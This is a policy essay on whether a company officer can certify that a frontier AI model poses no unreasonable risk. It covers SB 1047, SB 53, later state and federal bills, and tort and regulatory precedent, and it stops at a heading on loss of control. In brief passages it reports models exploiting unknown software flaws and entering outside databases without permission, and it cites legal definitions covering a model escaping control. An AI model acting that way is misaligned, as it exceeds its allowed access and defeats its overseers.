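# Certifying that an AI model poses no unreasonable risk when the harms are disputed

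## The proposed duty to certify and the laws passed since

Many laws require a company officer to sign a certificate, which states that a certain fact holds or that the company has met a certain duty. If the law treats a false certificate as perjury, the certificate is sworn, and the officer who signs it risks a criminal conviction. In 2024 California's legislature tried to extend certification to artificial intelligence. Its bill would have required a senior officer of every company that trained one of the largest AI models to certify each year that the company had complied with a list of safety duties. One of those duties was not to release a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe.

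In law, an unreasonable risk is one too great to impose on other people, given how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and how much it would cost to reduce the risk. This standard works well enough for a ladder or a car brake, because engineers can count the failures. It is harder to apply to AI models, because qualified experts disagree about whether some of the harms exist, how large they are and how to measure them. While they disagree, it is unclear whether anyone could check an officer's statement that a model poses no unreasonable risk.

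Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), raised the question in the California Legislature. It applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, known as frontier models. The bill defined "critical harms" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; losses on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime for a person; and, as a catch-all, "other grave harms" of comparable severity. It set no number for "mass casualties". It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so anyone assessing a model would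 have had to determine what it added to publicly available information.

### From excluding a possibility to taking reasonable care

Until June 2024, the bill's central term was "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to cause one of the listed catastrophes and would find that much harder without it. A developer could avoid most of the duties by determining that its model had no such capability. To do so, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for what other people might later do to the model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out.

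The California Legislature's amendments of June 5, 2024, softened this by requiring the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The draft defined reasonable assurance only by stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". (Auditors use the phrase differently, to mean the high but incomplete confidence behind an audit opinion.) The definition set no minimum level of confidence, so a developer who was 60 percent sure and one who was 95 percent sure could both have claimed to meet it.

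The June draft required three kinds of statement under penalty of perjury. A developer could claim the exemption before training by comparing the planned model with an existing one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, but had to swear to the basis for the claim. After training, the developer had to test the model and, within 30 days of releasing it, swear to the methods and results. If the model did not qualify for the exemption, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance every year. The certificate had to describe the nature and magnitude of the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have.

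The bill made some allowance for error and disagreement. A developer who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would have stayed within the law by reporting the mistake within 30 days of the end of training and shutting the model down until it met the other duties. A developer who ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk would have had no such protection. A risk would have counted as foreseeable once it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the federal standards agency, the bill's proposed new regulator, or a testing body that the agency or regulator cited. It is easier to establish that someone on that list has identified a risk than that the risk is real. But one competitor's alarming test result would have bound every other developer, even if most experts thought it was a bad test.

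The bill that both houses passed at the end of August no longer included the hazardous capabilities or the exemption. It referred instead to a developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The June draft had already forbidden developers to train or release a model while an unreasonable risk remained, but that was one prohibition among many. In the final text, the rest of the bill depended on the phrase "unreasonable risk".

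The final text used "unreasonable risk" in two ways. The first was in the duty of care. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court could look at the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, how faithfully staff had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, but all of them concerned conduct, so a judge could examine them without first settling how dangerous the model was. The second was in a flat prohibition on releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. On its face, the prohibition did not depend on care, knowledge or effort, so a developer who had done everything right would still break the law by releasing a model that was in fact too dangerous.

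### What the officer would have signed

The oath also disappeared between June and August. In place of the annual certification under penalty of perjury, the California Legislature required an annual "statement of compliance", which went to the state's attorney general. The signer was still the chief technology officer or a more senior officer. The first statement was due within 30 days of a model's first release or other use outside training and evaluation. It had to contain at least the following:

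- an assessment of the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, along with the outcome of the developer's own pre-release assessment of whether the model was capable of them;
- an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if everyone followed it;
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had read, the tests behind the statement and contact details for any outside parties whose work the officer had relied on.

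The June draft had no equivalent of the last item, only a catch-all for other information that the regulator might find useful. So the bill lost the threat of perjury but gained a source of evidence. Other provisions would have added to that evidence by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and to write the safety protocol so that an outsider could "readily ascertain" whether staff had followed it. From 2026 an independent auditor would also have examined compliance each year.

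The officer's statement also covered compliance with the whole section of the bill, which flatly prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. By signing, the officer was in effect declaring that no such risk existed. A careful officer who was deeply uncertain could still honestly provide the assessments and descriptions the statement required, but could not express that uncertainty in the declaration of compliance.

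No officer ever signed one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

### Ng's objection

The sharpest attack on the certificate came while the perjury clause was still in the bill. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies and teaching ventures, published a letter under the title *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. The wording he quoted ("critical harms", where the June 5 text had "hazardous capabilities") suggests that he was reading a draft from later that summer. Much of the letter concerns open-source software and the danger that lobbyists would capture the new regulator. The part about certification can be set out as an argument in steps:

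1. The signer must state the nature and magnitude of the harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable.
2. Even leading AI researchers do not know what those harms are.
3. So the signer cannot truthfully swear to them.
4. For the same reason, nobody else can check what the signer has sworn.

In his letter, Ng stated the first two steps and put the third as a question, asking how a team of developers is supposed to figure this out and declare it under penalty of perjury. He did not spell out the fourth, but it follows from the same premise and underlies another of his worries. He wrote that a developer might release a model with safeguards that seemed reasonable at the time, and that a few years later, after opinion had changed, a prosecutor might persuade a jury that they were unreasonable. If experts cannot say what the right answer is, the jury is closer to guessing than to checking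 the developer's judgment. Ng made the same complaint about the duty to protect a model in ways that were "appropriate in light of the risks", because researchers also disagree about what would be appropriate.

The argument is good, but each step assumes more than it first appears to. The first step treats the certificate as a list of facts about the future, but the bill, at least in its final form, required an assessment. A weather forecaster can honestly assess the chance of rain tomorrow without knowing whether it will fall. Similarly, an officer could write that the company's tests found the model gave some help with a dangerous task, that specialists interpreted the result in opposite ways, and that the company had planned for the worse interpretation. That would truthfully answer the itemized question, but it would not satisfy the flat prohibition, and Ng's point is strongest there.

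The second step described 2024 better than it describes 2026, and it was never equally true of every harm on the list. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California is carrying out its later AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that risks once thought hypothetical have become documented concerns. Their examples are models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and models that got into outside databases without permission. For cyberattacks, the argument has therefore moved from whether models can do such things to how much damage would follow, which is half of what the signer had to assess. The evidence about hacking does little to settle the dispute about biological weapons.

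As for the third step, perjury requires a lie, not just a mistake. Ng partly conceded this when he said that a developer might avoid the charge by showing that it relied on expert advice. The fourth step depends on what "check" means.

### Checking the model, the belief or the work

Suppose a company officer signs a statement that a new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and that the company tested for this before release. Verifying that statement could mean any of three tasks.

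The most ambitious option is to check whether the model in fact gives no meaningful help. The checker needs experiments comparing what people can do with and without the model, and some agreed view of how much help is meaningful. The experts' disagreement weakens this check the most, because a checker who reaches a different answer from the officer may only have taken the other side of the dispute.

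A checker might instead ask whether the officer believed the statement when signing it. Investigators can answer that from emails, meeting notes and the testimony of colleagues, without resolving the scientific question. If the company's biologists had told the officer that the model was dangerous and the officer signed anyway, the statement was insincere, even if the biologists turn out to be wrong.

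The checker might instead examine only whether the company ran the tests it listed, on the version of the model it released, before the date it gave, and reported all the results. Logs and records can settle this, and two competent checkers should reach the same answer.

The final text of SB 1047 covered the work done, the opinions held and the actual state of the model without separating them. The officer's description of how he or she had verified compliance concerned the work. The assessments of harm were the company's opinions, so a checker could test whether they were sincere and well reasoned, but hardly whether they were true. The prohibition on unreasonable risk concerned the model itself. The last step of Ng's argument is a strong objection to checking the model, but no objection to checking the officer's belief and almost none to checking the work.

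A company can do all the work it lists, and its officer can sign sincerely, but the model can still be dangerous. If a certificate says "this model poses no unreasonable risk" and passes only the two easier checks, it gives the public much less assurance than its wording implies.

### State law after the veto

California's next attempt, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), became law exactly a year after the veto. It does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and its safety duties do not include a sworn certificate or an annual statement of compliance by a senior officer. The closest it comes to a general duty of care is a non-binding statement in the preamble that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

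The law requires disclosure. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model over the 10^26 threshold, must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of the model. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

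The harm at issue is a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. As in SB 1047, information that is already public does not count. Legislators had now put a number on mass casualties and dropped the open-ended "other grave harms", which leaves less to dispute in the definition of the harm, but people can disagree as much as before about whether a given model carries a material risk of it.

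The larger change is that SB 53 uses its definition of risk to set what a developer must write about, whereas SB 1047 used its definition to limit what a developer could release. Under SB 53, a company could find a catastrophic risk, publish the finding and release the model anyway, and it would still meet these duties if its own framework allowed the release. Most of what California officials can enforce is therefore that a company has a framework, covers the listed topics in it and does what it published.

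The one exception, a rule that does apply to claims about the world, is that a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a false statement is still a violation if it was sincere but careless, or if it was reasonable but made in bad faith. An honest and careful developer does not break the law by being wrong, and in a field where experts disagree, this protection will cover many false statements.

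Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The verification part is unfinished. They also call on California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which implies that not enough people are able to do the checking yet.

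New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like the flat prohibition in the California bill, this rule depended on whether the risk actually existed. New York's lawmakers removed it in March 2026, and the remaining act follows California's pattern of requiring published frameworks and incident reports about catastrophic risk.

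Illinois's SB 315, which passed in 2026, resembles the California and New York laws but adds independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That description doesn't include a "no unreasonable risk" duty, so Illinois's law does not appear to have one. California's law has no such duty, and New York's had one that was later removed.

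### The bills in Congress

Federal lawmakers have been moving quickly. Most of their bills would have a regulator or a licensed inspector judge the risk, and would rely less on an officer's signature.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which appeared a few weeks after the Illinois bill passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the act on July 23, 2026. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets its own risk standard, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Private verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the largest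 developers met this standard. Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, has since released a revised version.

Two stronger bills followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and a discussion draft came out about two weeks later. Representative Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said in the announcement that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Taken literally, this asks for a check of the companies' work, and the draft would require much more. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and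 the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of these measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the other bill, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Hashim and colleagues mention no duty framed as "no unreasonable risk" in any of the three bills, and no sworn certificate. They also note that none of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still revive the duty. But "unacceptably dangerous" is similar to "unreasonable risk", and an official who has to apply it will face the disagreement that troubled Ng. At least the official doesn't have to swear to the answer and can send evaluators to investigate.

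The federal proposal closest to SB 1047 is a draft bill that nobody outside the negotiations has seen in full. In September 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were working on the bill, which would place a duty of care on the developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting from Senate aides and a lobbyist. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike the three bills above, the draft would override state AI laws.

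A duty of care governs conduct, so on these accounts the draft has SB 1047's requirement of reasonable care without its prohibition on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It may also contain something like the certificate. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary should be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Proof of steps is much easier to supply than proof of safety, though a lot would depend on who decides which steps are reasonable. The senators had not settled who would run the safety tests, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled. According to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that any committee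 vote would have to wait until after the November election.

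## What "unreasonable risk" means in law

Calling a risk unreasonable requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, and a value judgment about how much risk is too much. Two engineers might agree that a ladder will injure one user in 100,000 but disagree about whether that is too many. Or they might agree on the highest tolerable injury rate but disagree about whether the ladder exceeds it. Experts disagree about AI models in both ways, and better evidence can resolve only the disagreements about the estimate.

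### The Hand formula

American lawyers usually explain how the two fit together with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). On January 4, 1944, the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and nobody noticed the leak until the barge sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

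Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

In other words, people owe each other any precaution that costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that January days are short, that wartime traffic had crowded the harbor, and that tugs were constantly moving barges. He concluded from this that it was "a fair requirement" to keep someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether a barge needed an attendant at night, which he thought custom might settle.

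A numerical example shows how much a dispute among experts can matter under the formula. Suppose an AI model could cause a $1 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $50,000 a year would prevent it. Some experts put the chance of the loss at one in a million per year, and others at one in a thousand.

| Probability per year | Expected loss per year | Does the developer owe the $50,000 safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
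| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |

Averaging the two probabilities doesn't settle whether the developer owes the safeguard, because the answer depends on which average is used. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an expected loss of about $500,000, so the developer owes the safeguard. The geometric average, which suits estimates that differ by large multiples, is about 1 in 32,000. The expected loss is then about $32,000, and the developer doesn't owe it.

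The disagreement does not affect every decision, though. The break-even point for this safeguard is a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the experts only have to agree on whether the true probability is above or below that. A $500 safeguard is worth buying on either estimate, and a $2 million one is not worth buying on either. The disagreement matters for safeguards that cost between $1,000 and $1 million, and many real ones are likely to fall in that range. If a safeguard removes only a tenth of the risk, it is worth between $100 and $100,000, depending on the estimate.

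The formula contains value judgments. Someone must put a price on a life before L can include deaths. Multiplying P by L also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. An insurer might accept that, but many people would not for a catastrophe.

### When the government has to prove the risk

Regulators must decide whether a risk is too great before most of the harm occurs, and they must give reasons that a court can review. Their record is therefore a better guide than the barge case to what happens when there is little evidence.

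In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Nobody seriously disputed that benzene causes leukemia at high concentrations, but there was very little evidence about concentrations of 10 parts per million or less. Only one study, by the Dow Chemical Company, suggested a danger at those levels. It found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected. The study did not treat this as proof, because all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals. OSHA relied instead on a general policy of presuming that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and of setting the limit as low as was feasible.

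In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new exposure limit. Justice John Paul Stevens read the law's references to "safe" workplaces to mean that OSHA could regulate only a "significant risk". He wrote that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, just as driving a car can. OSHA therefore had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit was more likely than not to present a significant risk, and it had not tried to. Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion about the burden of proof, but OSHA later treated the significant-risk test as binding.

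Stevens gave two examples to illustrate what counts as a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. He left the agency to decide where to draw the line within that millionfold range. It did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could lean toward caution if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

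OSHA might have been able to meet this test. An industry witness had testified that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, a figure OSHA dismissed without offering one of its own. The witness's figure works out at 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, but 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might take seriously. The same estimate can seem negligible or alarming depending on the period it covers, so any law that requires a statement about risk ought to specify the period.

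The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated the risk from urea-formaldehyde foam numerically but still lost in court. In 1982 it banned the foam, an insulation pumped into the walls of houses, because the foam gave off formaldehyde gas. The law required the commission to show, with substantial evidence, that the foam posed an unreasonable risk of injury. The commission relied on both cancer and irritation of the eyes, nose and throat, and conceded in court that it needed both to justify the ban.

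The commission based its estimate of the cancer risk on an experiment in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing formaldehyde at an average of 14.3 parts per million. That concentration was nearly 180 times the average the commission had found in foam-insulated homes. The commission used a computer model to extrapolate from the rats to people, and estimated that living in such a home for nine years would add between 0 and 51 cancers per million residents.

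In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), Chief Judge Clark threw out the ban because he did not trust the data used in the model. Of the 1,164 homes in the commission's sample, 827 belonged to people who had complained about the foam, so the sample could not represent an average home. The rat experiment was so small that 20 more or 20 fewer cancers would have changed the prediction drastically. On irritation, a scientific committee had found that somewhat less than 20 percent of people might react at 0.25 parts per million, but it did not say how badly, and that concentration was well above the usual level in these homes. Clark said the finding was worth "exactly nothing" for judging whether the risk was unreasonable, because that requires knowing at least roughly how likely the injury is.

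The manufacturers had not shown that the foam was safe either. They cited 11 studies of about 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. Clark pointed out that studies of that size would be very unlikely to detect a risk of 51 in a million. At that rate, you would expect about half an extra cancer among 10,000 people. If the law had instead required each manufacturer to certify that its foam posed no unreasonable risk, and a court had asked for the same quality of proof, they would probably have failed too.

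When the evidence is thin, whoever has the burden of proof tends to lose, so the outcome is weak evidence about the product. The CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* reports that Solicitor General Rex Lee, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, declined to appeal but wrote that he did not disagree with the merits of the ban. Months after losing, the CPSC (1983) still considered the foam hazardous. OSHA's later decision about dust in cottonseed mills was similar. The U.S. Department of Justice recounted that every medical expert thought the dust had some biological effect and recommended monitoring the workers' health, but OSHA found "not sufficient evidence" of a significant risk, which is different from finding that there was no risk.

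Stevens noted that Congress sometimes shifts the burden of proof to companies, requiring them to show that their substances are safe. A duty to certify that an AI model poses no unreasonable risk would have a similar effect. It would protect the public against dangers that nobody can yet measure. It would also keep harmless models off the market if their developers couldn't prove the absence of unreasonable risk, or encourage officers to sign statements they couldn't support.

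### How much risk is too much

The benzene and formaldehyde rules failed because of their estimates, but no one doubted that asbestos could kill. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed more than 100 studies over ten years before banning almost all asbestos products in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act. At the time, the Act allowed the agency to restrict a chemical that presented an unreasonable risk, but only by "the least burdensome" adequate means. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

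The court that had rejected the foam ban also rejected this one, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith wrote that deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" means weighing the severity and likelihood of the injury against the harm done by the regulation, much as courts do in negligence cases. The EPA had to do that weighing and show that no milder measure would suffice. It had compared a total ban only with no further regulation under the Act, and had not worked out what labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve.

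Smith also broke the total down by product. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each, and banning asbestos shingles would save a third of a life at a rate of $72 million to $106 million per life. He did not set a limit, but said the EPA could not plausibly treat figures like these as reasonable. Most of the lives saved would have come from banning asbestos brakes. The agency had done its best work on that ban, and Smith was tempted to uphold it. But there was credible evidence that replacement brakes without asbestos might cause more fatal crashes, and the EPA had not studied the question. An officer certifying an AI model would similarly have to decide whether to judge the model as a whole or one use at a time, and whether to consider what people would use instead if the company withheld it.

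The EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years and argued that lives saved later justified the cost. Smith accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but would not let them serve as "a trump card". An argument for restricting AI to prevent a catastrophe that nobody can quantify would face the same difficulty under this reading of the law.

As Rothschild (2024) recounts, the EPA did not try again to ban a chemical under the original Act, which came to be seen as having no practical force. Congress rewrote the Act in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and considers it only when choosing what to do about the risk. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) is a rule addressing the unreasonable risk that the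 agency found in some uses of the most common form of asbestos. It came 35 years after the ban that Smith struck down.

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust even though the agency had not weighed their costs against their benefits. But the workplace law behind those limits never used the word "unreasonable". Chemicals law does, and the meaning of "unreasonable risk" in that law changed in 2016. Before then, a risk could count as reasonable because the remedy was expensive. The EPA must now decide how much danger is too much without considering cost, which is still a value judgment. A bill that requires officers to certify "no unreasonable risk" would need to specify which meaning it uses.

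The 2016 law also requires the EPA to make a finding on each new chemical before a manufacturer can begin production. Previously, a manufacturer could begin 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency intervened. The EPA can now find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it may present one, that it is "not likely" to present one, or that there is too little information to judge. In that last case, the EPA must impose whatever restrictions are needed to guard against an unreasonable risk while the uncertainty lasts.

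This is probably the closest that chemicals law comes to certifying that a product poses no unreasonable risk. But the regulator makes the statement, and even the favorable finding allows for some doubt. An official who cannot tell whether a chemical is dangerous can say so, and the law sets out what happens next, whereas SB 1047 gave the signing officer no equivalent option.

### Weighing a model's benefits against its risk

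Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The Act does not use the phrase "unreasonable risk".

This is close to the Hand formula, applied only to the precaution of not releasing the model. The burden of that precaution is the loss of the model's benefits, and if those are worth more than the expected harm, the developer may go ahead. The test is much less demanding about smaller precautions. Suppose the model in the earlier example brings benefits worth $2 billion a year. Its expected harm is at most $1 million, so it would pass easily with no safeguards, even though the more worried experts would consider the $50,000 safeguard well worth the cost. The definition alone does not require such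 safeguards, though they might be required by the minimum standards for safety frameworks that the bill tells regulators to set.

One advantage of the test is that it can make a dispute irrelevant, as it does here, where the model passes on every expert's estimate. The dispute matters again if the possible loss is $10 trillion. The same range of probabilities then gives an expected loss of between $10 million and $10 billion a year. The $2 billion benefit falls within that range, so whether the model passes depends on whose estimate is used.

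The benefits are also uncertain. Someone has to forecast the value of the medicines, software and saved labor that a model might bring, and the developer, who knows most about the model, has a reason to be optimistic. Comparing total benefits with total risks also ignores that a company and its customers may receive most of the benefits while strangers bear much of the risk. Negligence law exists largely to protect such strangers.

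The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the definition the benchmark for the bill's licensed assessors. An assessor would have to report at least every six months. Its lead official would sign each report to certify that it is accurate and complete, that the assessor was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules. The bill doesn't require the official to certify directly that the benefits outweigh the risk. But an assessor could lose its license if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

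In an emergency, the burden of proof would shift to the government. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, much as OSHA had to justify its benzene limit. If the evidence was weak, the government could find it hard to suspend a model even though the model had failed to satisfy its assessor.

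### The argument that juries already do this

Supporters of SB 1047 rejected the complaint that its central phrase, "unreasonable risk", was too vague. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls it an "extremely common legal standard" and defines it as a risk that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable". The definition is circular, but so is much of negligence law, which leaves juries to decide what is reasonable in each case. Juries do this in lawsuits over surgery and defective machines, often after hearing experts contradict each other. AI developers already have to take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, as the summary points out, so if the standard were unworkable in SB 1047, it would be unworkable there too.

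That is a fair defense of the phrase in a lawsuit. It is less convincing as a defense of the certificate, because juries mostly apply the standard after someone has been hurt. By the time Hand considered the *Anna C*, he knew that she had broken loose, what had damaged her, how much was lost and which precaution would have saved her. He still had to ask how likely the accident had looked beforehand, but only about one accident and one precaution. An officer who certifies a model before any harm has occurred has to consider every serious way in which it might go wrong and every precaution that might have been worth taking. (Hindsight has its own problem, which is that accidents tend to look more predictable once they have happened.)

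A jury also only has to decide the case in front of it. The legal system tolerates two juries reaching opposite verdicts on similar evidence about different companies, but such disagreement is harder to tolerate in a system for checking certificates. If two competent checkers can look at the same model and tests and disagree about whether the officer's statement was true, a developer can't know in advance whether it is safe to sign, and the public can't know how much to trust the signature.

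Regulators are the best counterexample, since they do apply the standard in advance, but they do it slowly. The foam ban followed a six-year investigation, and the asbestos ban took ten years even though asbestos was one of the best-studied hazards in industry. Courts overturned both bans, though many safety rules survive review, including the cotton dust limits. Cotton dust, however, had disabled large numbers of workers before OSHA regulated it. Stevens noted that in some American mills it affected as many as 30 percent of the workers in certain rooms. Engineers who aim for the "absence of unreasonable risk" in automated cars can count crashes, but there may be no comparable record for an AI model that might help someone make a weapon.

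SB 1047 postponed part of the problem. According to the summary, courts could have fined a developer for most violations only if they caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a judge deciding on a fine would usually have had an accident, or something close to one, to examine. But courts could also have ordered a developer to change what it was doing even if no harm had occurred. And the officer would have had to sign soon after release, when the company's own tests might have been the only evidence.

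## Four ways a harm can be ill defined

Critics who say that the harms of AI are not well defined may mean any of four things. A law may leave its list of harms open. Experts may dispute whether a harm can happen at all. They may agree that it can happen but dispute how large it is. Or they may have no agreed way to measure it. These problems affect a certificate differently, and research can ease only some of them.

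Andrew Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, devised a way of sorting such problems. In *Keep It Complex* (2010), he asked how well people understand what might happen, and whether they have good grounds for saying how likely it is. The answers give four conditions:

| | People understand the possible outcomes | People dispute or don't know the possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
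| **They can estimate the probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **They cannot** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

A casino faces risk in this narrow sense, because it knows both the outcomes and the odds. The owner of an unusual dam faces uncertainty, because everyone knows what a collapse would do but too few similar dams exist to give a trustworthy probability. Ambiguity can persist even when an event is certain. Two neighbors may agree that a new road will cut through a wood but disagree about whether that counts as damage. The chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 worked in ignorance. They could not have put a probability on damage to the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of it.

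Stirling argued that experts are pressured to treat all four conditions as risk and to give policymakers a single answer. A certificate of "no unreasonable risk" adds to that pressure. The Hand formula multiplies a probability by a loss, so it works properly only for harms in the top left box of the table. Most of the disputed harms of AI belong in the other boxes.

### An open list of harms

SB 1047's list of critical harms ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, which would have helped a signer a little. But the clause required similarity only in severity, not in how the harm came about. If a model's trading set off a market crash, the losses would easily exceed the bill's $500 million threshold for cyberattacks, though a lawyer could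 argue that a crash doesn't threaten public safety. A hundred suicides over several years might count as mass casualties or as separate deaths.

No experiment could settle such questions, so this is mostly a case of ambiguity. It is also partly a case of ignorance, because an officer cannot test a model for a harm that nobody has imagined. The drafters probably intended that, since a catch-all is meant to cover whatever they failed to think of.

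The safety frameworks that AI companies have published suggest how officers might have filled the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compares the frameworks of 12 developers. Most cover weapons and cyberattacks, but the other harms they list vary. Google, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 included manipulation, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. NVIDIA and Cohere included discrimination. Only xAI and the Korean company Naver listed loss of control by name, though several others listed related abilities, such as a model's capacity to copy itself. None listed emotional dependence on a chatbot. These companies were not interpreting SB 1047, and some may have left out a harm because they handle it elsewhere. Still, officers at different companies would probably have listed different harms under "other grave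 harms".

This is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because legislators can delete the clause, as California did in SB 53. But the law then does not cover harms that nobody foresaw.

### Whether people could lose control of a model

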